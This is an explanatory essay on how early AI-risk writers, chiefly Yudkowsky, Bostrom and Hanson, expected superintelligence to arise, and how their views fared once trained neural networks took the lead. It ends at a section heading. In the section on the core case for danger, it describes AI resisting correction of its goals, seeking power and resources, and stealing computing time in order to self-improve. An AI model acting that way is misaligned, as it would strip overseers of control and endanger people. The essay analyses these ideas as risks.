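# How early AI risk writers have revised or defended their expected routes to superintelligence since 2020

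## The routes that were expected and the route that was taken

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field people care about. None exists yet. Between the late 1990s and about 2015, a few writers argued that people might well build one, and that it could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Most also had views about how superintelligence would arise. Some expected engineers to copy a human brain into a computer. Others expected designers to write a program they understood, which would then rewrite itself until it surpassed their intelligence.

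The most capable AI systems of 2026 came about in neither way. They are large neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of human writing and other data, and whose inner workings the companies only partly understand. This raises the questions of how the early writers have interpreted the difference and whether those who misjudged the route deserve less trust on the danger. In this debate, a route is the technical means by which human-level or superhuman machine intelligence first arrives. A route expectation is a view about which route will get there first, whether or not its holder gave it a probability.

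Seven of the early writers matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Berkeley nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and coined the term "friendly AI". Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long been Yudkowsky's main opponent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, later worked on AI at FHI. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom in 2008. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with both MIRI and FHI, wrote guest posts for Hanson and Yudkowsky's long online debate that same year. Stuart Russell, a computer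 scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

### Five routes, one of them really three

The second chapter of Bostrom's book lists five routes: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*.

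Brain emulation, or uploading, would copy a particular person's brain. Bostrom described the procedure in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in September 2014. Technicians would freeze or vitrify the brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the neural connections in the images and combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. The resulting emulation, or "em", would run on a very large computer and should behave as the original person would, though Bostrom expected cruder and somewhat distorted copies to come first. The route needs much better instruments and computers but no deep new theory of intelligence, because technicians could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence.

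Biological enhancement would make people smarter. Better nutrition brings modest gains, but genetics might bring far larger ones, particularly through iterated embryo selection, which would fit many rounds of selection into a single human generation. Bostrom thought such techniques might yield a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He had less hope for brain-computer interfaces, implants that connect the brain to machines, because they carry serious health risks, the eyes and ears already take in information well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. The remaining non-AI route is networks and organisations, where better communications and incentives would make a large group of people collectively superintelligent, even if none of its members were.

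Bostrom argued that having several possible paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that humanity will reach it by one of them. But he also held, according to Grace's notes, that the choice of path might matter a lot even if the resulting capabilities were similar. People who now say the route is unimportant rely on his first point, but they also have to address the second.

Researchers were sharply divided on emulation. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked them which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them pick more than one. Of the participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% picked emulation, but according to Grace, 0% of respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

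The remaining route is artificial intelligence itself, which covers at least three different things. Much of the later disagreement depends on which of them a writer meant.

Symbolic AI, also known as "good old-fashioned AI", consists of symbols and rules that people write by hand. For example, a programmer enters the fact that birds have wings, and a reasoning procedure draws conclusions from it. The best-known attempt is Cyc, for which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues spent decades entering common sense piece by piece.

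Designed self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky called seed AI, starts from a modest program that its makers understand. The program examines its own code, finds an improvement, becomes a little better at finding improvements, and repeats the process. This loop is recursive self-improvement, and a fast run of it from modest to superhuman ability is an intelligence explosion. The collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI need not be symbolic, and in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called semantic networks, a standard symbolic device, poisonous to AI research.

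The trained-network route begins with many simple arithmetical units and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are initially random. The network guesses something, such as the next word of a sentence. A procedure then calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a vast amount of text. People choose the architecture, the data and the measure of success, but they do not write the network's knowledge themselves and can decipher only a little of it from the weights.

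Bostrom did consider a related method, rerunning evolution inside a computer. A quick calculation suggested that this would take more computing power than would be available for a century or so, unless somebody made it more efficient. One participant in Grace's reading group suggested a way to do that. Evolution has to test variants organism by organism, whereas the standard procedure for training a neural network in effect evaluates a huge number of similar variants at once. The participant thought an equivalent trick could reduce the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude.

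Few early writers listed trained networks as a separate route. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a post of 18 November 2008 in which Hanson set out what he believed the two agreed on. He wrote that feasible approaches included emulation and direct hand-coding, the latter based on a few big insights and many small ones. Hanson expected emulation to succeed first and took Yudkowsky to expect hand-coding. The word "included" means the list may be incomplete, so the post does not rule out trained networks, but the disagreement it describes is between emulation and hand-coding.

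### The core case for danger

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous comes in many versions. Most rest on four premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It would probably have goals that its makers did not intend.
3. It would seek power.
4. People could not correct it afterwards.

The usual evidence for Premise 1 is the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, so physical matter can support it, although we can infer little from this about how much effort engineers would need. There is also no obvious reason why the human level should be the upper limit.

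Premise 2 draws on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argued that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it cannot show on its own that unintended goals are likely. Bostrom also noted that it does not make it easy in practice to give a machine whatever goal one likes. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) addressed this limitation with two more claims. Human values are complex, in that even an idealised description of them would be very long. They are also fragile, in that getting 90% of them right does not secure 90% of what people care about, just as dialling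 90% of a phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to its owner.

Premise 3 rests on instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any long-term goal is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists, still has that goal, and has more resources. Agents with quite different final goals therefore have reasons to pursue the same means, even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct. The thesis describes a tendency and allows exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others could rely on its promises.

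Premise 4 follows in part from the same reasoning, since an agent with a reason to keep its goals has a reason to resist having them corrected. It also depends on how quickly an AI could become more intelligent. In MIRI's account, a sufficiently smart AI could improve its own algorithms, or buy or steal computing time, and reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of quick gains. Hanson thought this far-fetched. In 2008 he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%.

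None of the four premises mentions a route, and according to the route-independence claim, the core case holds about equally well however the machine comes to exist. But the route matters at one point in Bostrom's own paper. He gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want: its designers might be competent enough to give it the goal they chose, it might inherit its motives from a human template, or it might have convergent reasons of the kind just described. An em could inherit the motives of the person whose brain it copies, as long as the copying did not corrupt them. So the support for Premise 2 is different for an em than for a seed AI, and a network trained on the writings of millions of people is not obviously like either.

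### How trained networks pulled ahead

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its neural networks had learned from records of human games and then from playing against themselves. But AlphaGo also used a more conventional search through possible future moves, and it could only play Go, so a sceptic could reasonably see it as a specialised tool.

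That was harder with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions or do simple sums after a few examples in the prompt. The same method also kept working at larger scale. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and that training its 2023 successor, GPT-4, took 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many.

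After that, companies turned models that answered questions into agents. An agent is a model running in a loop with access to tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that coding agents would that year take instructions through office chat software and make substantial changes to code on their own, but would remain unreliable in practice. By June 2026 companies were promoting models for their ability to work on long tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced a model that led on nearly every benchmark the company had tested and was strongest on long and complex tasks.

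Mathematics shows how far this had gone by the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the following day with several checking programs. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in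 the argument.

A model that can do this is still not better than people at nearly everything, and the remaining progress toward superintelligence could happen differently. Trained networks might design another kind of AI. They might also improve their own successors, which would be the self-improvement Yudkowsky pictured but without its defining feature, a design that its makers understand. For now, trained networks are far ahead of both ems and seed AIs.

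### Sorting the old remarks and the new replies

The early writers were not always forecasting when they discussed methods, so not every mention of a method can be judged as a right or wrong prediction.

Hanson's guess that emulation would come first is a forecast of which route will work. He also forecast that emulation would take about two to six decades from 2008. If a working emulation appeared in 2045, his timing would be right even though emulation had not come first.

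In his Conversation article, Bostrom described which routes to superintelligence he preferred on safety grounds, but he wrote that nobody knew which would get there first, so his preferences should not be read as predictions. He called it more desirable to work out AI mathematically, from first principles, than to borrow tricks from the brain or rely on brute computing force, because the mathematical approach would require programmers to understand what they were building. He added that enhancing human beings first was perhaps the most attractive path of all. His book does forecast that AI would fairly likely arrive before brain emulation, a passage one reader copied out in the notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*. The trained-network route combines a brain-inspired design with enormous computing power, both of which he had considered less desirable.

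Other remarks criticize somebody's argument. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that enthusiasts for early neural networks, who boasted that their networks had the parallel architecture of the brain, should have claimed at most that of an earthworm. One can reject that boast and still believe that neural networks will succeed, so the remark doesn't show whether Yudkowsky believed they would.

A writer's plan for their own project is weaker evidence of what they expected than a forecast is. In 2013, MIRI wrote that the world needed a team able to build a self-improving AI with stable goals before a rival hacked together a sloppier one. It also mentioned programs that rewrite themselves by genetic algorithms as one way an intelligence explosion might start. That plan made sense only if a less careful project could finish first. The plan is still some evidence of what MIRI expected, since people rarely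 spend years on a method that they think has no chance of arriving in time.

The early writers' replies since 2020 need the same care. A writer may concede that the old expectation was wrong, but the concession may cover only a claim about neural networks and leave every claim about danger in place. A writer may instead reinterpret the old text, saying for example that readers mistook a criticism or a plan for a forecast. This can be checked against the text and how its first readers understood it. Some maintain that their route will still come first, or that progress on the present one will stop, which only time can test. Others reply that the route does not matter. That reply moves the argument from the historical record back to the four premises. Anyone who makes it must show that each premise, especially Premise 2, is as well supported for a trained network as it was for the machine they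 originally had in mind.

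## What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks before deep learning succeeded

Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks several times between 1998 and 2008, and these remarks are probably the most disputed texts in this debate. He often made them while mocking someone, and he never attached a probability to them. They include forecasts of the route, forecasts of timing, preferences on safety grounds, criticisms of other people's arguments, and plans for his own work. His critics tend to quote the criticisms as if they were forecasts, while his defenders tend to treat the forecasts as criticisms.

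### Programming thought by hand

Yudkowsky's earliest and bluntest remark on neural networks was a reply to a mailing list member who proposed copying the brain's neural network in September 1998. The member wrote that artificial networks were still very simple but already worked well on some tasks, so memory, analogy and imagination could be expected to emerge from better ones. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) called both connectionism and its traditional rival, classical AI, "flat wrong". He defined classical AI as the idea that computers think by manipulating meaningful symbols, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so people have to catch it in a neural net. He argued that thought would not materialise inside a network and that people would have to program it "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK".

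In the email, Yudkowsky was partly describing a plan. He was defending the seed AI from his own design document, which would have a high-level mind directing fast, stupid algorithms much as a person uses a pocket calculator. But by writing "has to", he also made a forecast about which methods can work. Trained networks have refuted that forecast, since nobody programmed by hand what today's language models can do. He had turned nineteen the week he wrote the email, which bears on how much the error should count against him.

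By 2002, Yudkowsky had a much more elaborate theory. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* divides general intelligence into many specialised, interdependent processes and describes them on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The theory is mainly a plan, since it describes what a mind needs and therefore what its builders would have to supply. Its account of the mind could be right even if the plan was unnecessary, because a neural network might develop specialised processes during training that no one had designed. The paper also criticises an argument by remarking that enthusiasts should have compared their networks to an earthworm, a criticism Yudkowsky used again six years later.

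He also came to think poorly of the paper. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a later account of how his views had changed, he wrote that in 2002 he had thought he was against human-like AI while still looking to the human brain for inspiration. He dated the end of his "folly" to when he first understood the general idea of an optimization process, which covers natural selection as well as human planning. So the texts of 1998 and 2002 show his early views, and the views he held shortly before deep learning took off are in his writing from 2007 and 2008.

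### The fear of powerful techniques that cannot be made safe

In his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could invent friendliness at the last moment and add it to a finished AI. His examples of unsuitable designs were neural networks and evolutionary programming, two families of techniques that had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades". He considered neural networks opaque because their users had no idea how they reached their decisions and could not easily find out. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, gave people code that he said did what they asked most of the time under the conditions they had tested, but might also do something else.

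Neither met a requirement he had set for Friendly AI. The system he proposed would rewrite itself repeatedly, and each rewrite had to preserve exactly the same goal. If its makers could not identify the goal in the original system, they could not check that a rewrite had preserved it. In what he called the nightmare scenario, humanity has a catalogue of mature, powerful and public techniques that combine to produce an unfriendly AI, and would have to redo thirty years of research to build a friendly one. He compared this to the Y2K problem, where programmers had failed to foresee what later software would need.

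Yudkowsky was stating preferences on safety grounds and giving a warning. He gave the warning no probability, so it isn't a forecast, but it looks prescient in 2026, when the leading method is powerful, widely published and still largely opaque. However, he imagined many techniques being combined, whereas much of the progress since has come from training one broad kind of system on more data with more computing power. He also judged neural networks unsuitable for a seed AI with a provably stable goal, and an engineer who isn't trying to build one might judge them differently.

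### The posts of 2007 and 2008

The remaining texts are blog posts, and their tone has not helped Yudkowsky. On 12 October 2007 he published *The "Outside the Box" Box*, about people who try to be original but choose the same idea as everyone else. He had already discussed this habit of retrieving a stored answer instead of working one out in *Cached Thoughts*. His AI example in the October post was neural networks. He complained that everyone outside the field believed logical AI had failed for decades and brain-like networks were the revolutionary alternative. He wrote that the supposed revolution was about thirty years old and had produced no general intelligence, and he compared it to an ageing hippie.

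The post criticizes the reputation of neural networks, and an idea can be old, fashionable among outsiders and still correct. But its joke relies partly on the lack of results up to that point, and a reader in 2007 is unlikely to have concluded that networks were promising.

*Logical or Connectionist AI?*, posted on 17 November 2008, is more careful and much more informative. Yudkowsky began with the perceptron, a network from 1957 with a layer of inputs and a single output. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total. This means it can only separate cases that, when plotted, lie on opposite sides of a straight line or flat surface. It therefore fails on "exclusive or", the rule that the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the four combinations are plotted as the corners of a square, the two yes-cases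 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the two no-cases.

Adding layers does not help if each layer only multiplies and adds, because a chain of such layers is equivalent to a single one. Layers with a curved response can solve the problem, but for years nobody knew how to train them. Backpropagation made this possible by working out each weight's share of the error, starting at the output and moving backwards one layer at a time. Yudkowsky thought this method so obvious in hindsight that he would have guessed it took a few hours to discover, but by his count it took seventeen years.

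Yudkowsky understood and respected the basic method behind today's systems. He wrote that backpropagation worked well in practice on a wide class of problems and contained deeper mathematics than the syllogisms of symbolic AI. He called a neural network "more analyzable" than a traditional logical program, because it did more of its cognitive work on a chip, where he could look at it, while the logical program depended on what a human operator had typed in. This is in slight tension with the essay in which he criticised networks for being opaque, but the two can be reconciled, because a network could be easier to study than a badly designed logic program and still be opaque.

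The way neural networks were marketed annoyed Yudkowsky. Promoters associated them with chaos, intuition and freedom, in opposition to cold logic, and inferred from the failure of logical systems that networks must be the answer. Yudkowsky objected that the failure of ten thousand designs doesn't show which other design will work. Many methods belonged to neither camp. Bayesian networks, which calculate how probable one thing is given others, are parallel and can learn from data, yet provably follow from the laws of probability. A running robot that had impressed him used about twenty simulated neurons, each with its own name and equation, and its builders knew exactly how it worked. He also pitied people whose idea of originality was to combine logic with neural nets. AlphaGo later did something broadly similar by combining neural networks with conventional search.

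In the post's one clear forecast about a route, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think symbolic AI systems, usually called GOFAI, would ever become generally intelligent, "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He said he based this on his own view of intelligence, not on the record of failures. He said of neural networks only that they too had been "failing" for thirty years, by which he meant "not yet succeeding", and that this fact alone did not support any particular conclusion.

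Yudkowsky was less guarded in the comments. Someone posting under the name of Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who had helped to expose the perceptron's limits, argued that even many-layered networks could not learn to tell whether a picture showed one connected object or several. Yudkowsky replied that if this was true, it was not too surprising, since connectedness is a property of the whole picture and most networks detected local features. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." His point about connectedness was a judgement about the networks of the time, but the added remark expresses a general dislike. He didn't say there whether he disliked their prospects, their safety or their supporters.

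The next day he published *Failure by Analogy*, which attacks the inference that X will do what Y does because X resembles Y. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation shares "the spiderwebby look" with a brain, but otherwise resembles it about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains might work well because natural selection had refined them for so long, and that neurons might merely be the material evolution had available. Having wings like a bird's is not why an aeroplane flies. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but they could calculate, without mentioning birds, that their machine would fly.

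Yudkowsky applied the same test to computing power. If someone estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, bought a computer that could do as many, and expected intelligence to emerge, he wanted them to justify both the figure and the idea that computing power has much to do with intelligence, without pointing to a human brain. This was a fair demand in 2008. People have since watched networks become more capable as they received more computing power, so they can now defend the connection without mentioning brains. Even so, accepting the crude analogy in 2008 would have pointed someone in a more useful direction than dismissing it.

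All of this is criticism of arguments. The closest thing to a forecast is a comment under the post that appears to be Yudkowsky's. It replied to a reader who had argued that an accurate enough simulation of a brain would be intelligent, whatever one thought of analogies. The commenter agreed that uploading would eventually succeed, said that "fully-understood-AGI" would too, and asked which would come first, unless some method of enhancing human intelligence came before both. The comment did not mention a general AI that its makers did not fully understand. That omission may mean little in an informal comment, but it matches the choice between emulation and hand-coding that Hanson described on the same day.

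### "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 7 December 2008 in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted in the book of their debate. The essay includes a conversation with an admirer of neural networks who thought it wonderful that they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky did not dispute that they solved problems, but answered that it is bad not to know how your AI works.

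Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly". You need a concept of lift, he argued, to see how something unlike a bird might stay in the air. He then listed five popular proposals for creating AI without understanding intelligence: wait for computers as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on them, hope that intelligence emerges from the internet, put a huge quantity of knowledge into a machine, duplicate a brain, and evolve an AI by natural selection. He conceded that the last two would work eventually, given enough time and resources. He did not say this of the other three, though he did not call them impossible either.

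At least some sympathetic readers took a stronger message from the post. *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, part of a later rereading of Yudkowsky's old posts organised by volunteers, summarises it as saying that trying to create intelligence without understanding it is a common failure mode, and that anyone who wants real progress should understand what they are trying to make.

This text comes closest of those from 2007 and 2008 to a forecast about trained networks. It mixes a preference about safety, that an AI you don't understand is bad, with an expectation about capability, that such an AI will be hard to build. Most of the later dispute is about the expectation.

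### Whether he predicted that networks would fail

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a long reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had explained why he expected AI to kill everyone. Pope linked to one of the 2008 posts as an explanation of why Yudkowsky did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks. He added in parentheses that, more precisely, the post explained why Yudkowsky dismissed an analogy with the brain as a reason to expect this.

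The dispute is mostly about the difference between those two descriptions. One commenter replied that Pope had misread the post. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky had said only that sharing one feature with the brain did not guarantee sharing its intelligence, not that nobody could make an AI out of neural networks. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had been right, because architecture mattered a great deal and a researcher whose only plan was to make a network wider would not have reached general AI. In a related argument, another participant said that the training task mattered because predicting text rewards competence in many subjects and comes with an enormous supply of examples. The same network trained only on chess, in this participant's view, would not have acquired that breadth.

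This defence is a correct reading of *Failure by Analogy*. The post is about whether an inference is valid, and one can believe a conclusion while thinking that almost everyone who holds it does so for poor reasons. *Logical or Connectionist AI?* also supports the defence, because in it Yudkowsky explicitly declined to infer anything from the networks' thirty years without success. The example of the moon-sized computer shows that he was willing to say directly that a method would never work.

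Critics on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's posts now live, had a better argument than any single quotation could provide. One of them suggested taking all the remarks together and asking whether they were more likely to come from someone who expected neural networks to succeed or from someone who did not. The ageing hippies, the voodoo doll and "no fan of neurons" are all much easier to imagine coming from someone who did not. This shows that Yudkowsky did not expect networks to succeed, which is a weaker claim than that he expected them to fail. A writer who gave them a 5% chance and one who gave them 30% might both have written these posts, and because Yudkowsky gave no number, we cannot tell from the posts which he was.

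One defender suggested that Yudkowsky might have recognised the potential of neural networks and kept quiet, because drawing attention to a powerful and unsafe method would have been irresponsible. The critic answered that someone with this worry would do better to say nothing than to publish mockery. Yudkowsky could also have recorded the forecast as a hash, a string computed from the text that reveals nothing at the time but lets the author prove later what it said. Nothing in the posts suggests a secret forecast. The two then largely agreed that the networks of 2007 needed further ideas before they could do what modern ones do, but that "work on neural networks" would still have been good advice. They also largely agreed that Yudkowsky's failure to see this is evidence against his judgement of which research directions would pay off, though not necessarily against his judgement of which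 would be safe.

A discussion in 2010 provides some evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone gave him a chance to say that the machine learning of the day could not lead to general AI, and he didn't say it. He said that projects advertising themselves as artificial general intelligence failed immediately, but he attributed this to the kind of people who chose that label. He thought a sane academic who had solved part of the problem would call the work ordinary AI to protect their reputation. His answer doesn't rule out neural networks, though it expresses no enthusiasm for them.

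### Gwern's defence

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who argued early that making networks larger would keep making them more capable, offered a third reading. He was replying to Yarrow Bouchard's LessWrong question *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (2023), which contrasted the 2008 posts with a talk from 2023. In the talk, Yudkowsky said that AI smarter than humanity might be only zero to two breakthroughs away, each about as large as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

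According to Gwern, Yudkowsky never denied that neural nets could work. His main objection was that they were black boxes, which would be far harder to make safe than systems designed to be mathematically tractable from the start. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern himself and practically everyone else in their circle who had looked at the subject. Gwern recalled that in 2008 he already found it obvious that neural networks must be able to produce general intelligence, because human beings are neural networks, but the networks of the time were unimpressive. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tirelessly promoted his laboratory's work, had little better to show than a win in a contest to recognise handwritten digits. The one person Gwern exempted from the mistake about timing was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, though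 he based this partly on discoveries in neuroscience that turned out not to matter much.

The part about safety is well supported. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote very nearly what Gwern attributes to him, when he had no failed forecast to excuse. Gwern's account of the period also helps explain the tone of the posts. When Yudkowsky ridiculed neural networks in 2008, there had been no string of dramatic successes for him to ignore.

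"Never" is too strong, however, because Yudkowsky wrote in a 1998 email that thought does not materialise inside a neural network and has to be programmed by hand. The claim about hand programming plainly excludes learned intelligence, so he was not only rejecting the magical way in which enthusiasts talked. Gwern's defence works better if it covers only the later texts.

The claim about timing is harder to test, because Yudkowsky gave no date for networks in any of these texts. His one comment about dates, in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, answered people who said that AI was thirty years away and that nobody needed to work on friendliness yet. He argued that if a method as simple as backpropagation took seventeen years, a theory of friendly AI could easily take thirty. That argument concerns the speed of mathematical research, not when networks would become powerful. So the view that he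 merely expected powerful networks to arrive later than they did rests on what Gwern remembers of their circle and on what Yudkowsky has said since. In 2023 he admitted that stacking layers had already gone further than he thought it would, which concerns how far the method could go as well as how soon.

### Building what nobody understands

The most vulnerable claim in the 2008 posts is that intelligence will not come from a system whose builders do not understand it. Yudkowsky can't have meant that this was impossible in principle, since evolution produced human beings without understanding anything, and *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* itself allows that evolving an AI or copying a brain would work in the end. The practical version of the claim is that people without a theory of intelligence will make little progress in any reasonable time. The comparison with flight makes this point,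 and the volunteers took the same point from it in their summary.

A reader objected to the practical version of the argument long before the current systems existed, in the discussion under *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. The reader pointed out that people can build things they do not understand, and that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed the alternatives. The reader thought it was fine for Yudkowsky to have beliefs about what would probably work, but said he was presenting them as certainties.

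The history of flight also partly contradicts Yudkowsky. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the first hot-air balloon to carry people, mistakenly believed that smoke lifted it. They succeeded because they had seen cloth rise over a fire and were willing to experiment. One of Yudkowsky's critics used the example to argue that builders often start with many observations and some freedom to tinker, and that the theory comes afterwards. Deep learning has developed in much the same way.

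Some defenders have tried to rescue the practical version by suggesting that gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights, does most of the building of modern AI, rather than people. They argue that it needs huge amounts of data and computing power because it works without understanding. On this view, Yudkowsky was right that building without understanding is inefficient. But he could have drawn the opposite lesson. He accepted that blind evolution would succeed given enough resources, and three weeks earlier he had explained a blind procedure that uses far more information about each error than evolution does. Yudkowsky had made both points by 2008 but did not combine them, and the participant in Grace's reading group did so in 2014.

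Another suggestion is that Yudkowsky meant only that running a fixed neural algorithm on a bigger computer would fail. This criticism would not apply to modern systems, because their training finds new algorithms that no programmer supplied. The wording of the proposal he attacked permits this reading. But he knew that networks learn their weights, and if he thought this made an important difference, it is odd that he did not mention it.

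Yudkowsky's practical claim, that understanding had to come first, was wrong. He meant an understanding of intelligence itself, comparable to a theory of lift. Nobody had that when networks began to write programs and prove theorems, and nobody has much of it now. A better reply in his defense is that the builders of modern networks know a good deal about why some architectures train well and how performance improves with scale, but this is not the understanding he asked for. The claim was also more than a remark about other people's reasoning, because his institute's choice of research depended on it. A team that expects understanding to come first will spend its time on theory.

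The safety version is that people who build an AI they do not understand cannot expect it to turn out well. The success of trained networks is not evidence against this claim, and makes it more urgent if it is true. Both versions appear in the same post, so his critics and defenders can each quote it to support their views.

### The Facebook recollection

The posts end several years before the deep learning boom, and people have described Yudkowsky's views in the years between from memory. In the 2023 question, Bouchard recalled a Facebook discussion from between 2014 and 2017. As Bouchard remembered it, Yudkowsky said that the success of deep learning had shifted his opinion, but that he still did not think neural networks were "the royal road to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Bouchard also thought that Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI, but said this part was less clear.

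Bouchard was less cautious at the end of 2025, when MIRI asked for donations on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Bouchard argued that the institute had never explained its founder's change of mind, and said that Yudkowsky was still claiming around 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general intelligence. In other comments, Bouchard gave the date as about 2017 and described remembering the exchange vividly.

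Another user replied that the claim looked made up, and quoted the sentence about the moon-sized computer. The user also cited *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which is critical of symbolic AI. Bouchard insisted that the Facebook exchange had happened, but was unsure what sort of system Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky may have distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI, or changed his mind since 2008. The other user asked to see the post, and said that if Yudkowsky had written this, it would count against his record as a forecaster.

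On 18 January 2026, after checking the recollection, Bouchard added corrections to at least four comments in the space of half an hour, striking it out in some of them. In the notices, Bouchard says that the comments misremembered important details of exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, from around 2016 to 2018. Bouchard asks readers to treat the earlier account as unreliable memory and refers them to a separate write-up of the old comments.

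The correction removes the only specific evidence offered in the exchange that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI in the mid-2010s. That claim was always hard to reconcile with what he had published. Neither the notices nor the withdrawn recollection shows that he had embraced deep learning by then.

Part of the confusion may have come from the term "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI). A third participant observed that people use it for anything from deduction with hand-written symbols to every method other than deep learning, including evolutionary programs and much of statistics. In an older LessWrong thread, one commenter said they used the term to include game-tree search, which AlphaGo relied on. The same commenter remembered Yudkowsky in 2008 as fairly agnostic about methods, except that he ruled out projects like Cyc. Someone who accurately remembers a person defending "GOFAI" may therefore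 not be remembering a defense of hand-written rules.

It is still uncertain when Yudkowsky changed his mind. One person who answered the 2023 question guessed that it was during AlphaGo's match in 2016, because someone who had worked at MIRI had mentioned that the match surprised him. That account is second-hand, and he could have been surprised by one result without changing his view of the whole method. His own public statements are better evidence, and the clearest of them date from after 2020.

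## What Yudkowsky has conceded since 2020 and what he has not

The earliest dated evidence of a change comes from the research of his institute, MIRI. In 2017 it started a mostly unpublished research programme to find a way of building advanced AI that did not start from deep learning. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI and later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, said in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed".

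Soares had hoped to find practical new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent and that people could align, meaning give the goals they intended. By December 2020, neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make this their main work. Soares could not tell whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. But progress was too slow, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the project.

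MIRI's research leaders gave up their plan for a new foundation for AI because they thought it would probably come too late, and that decision is evidence about what they expected. Such a foundation helps only if the first AGI is built on it, and Soares no longer expected his to be ready. He and Yudkowsky did not adopt rival approaches, however. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, and thought their own next projects would probably look unlike whatever was popular. Their concession was also compatible with believing that trained networks would stall and that somebody else's idea would overtake them.

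### The 2021 conversations

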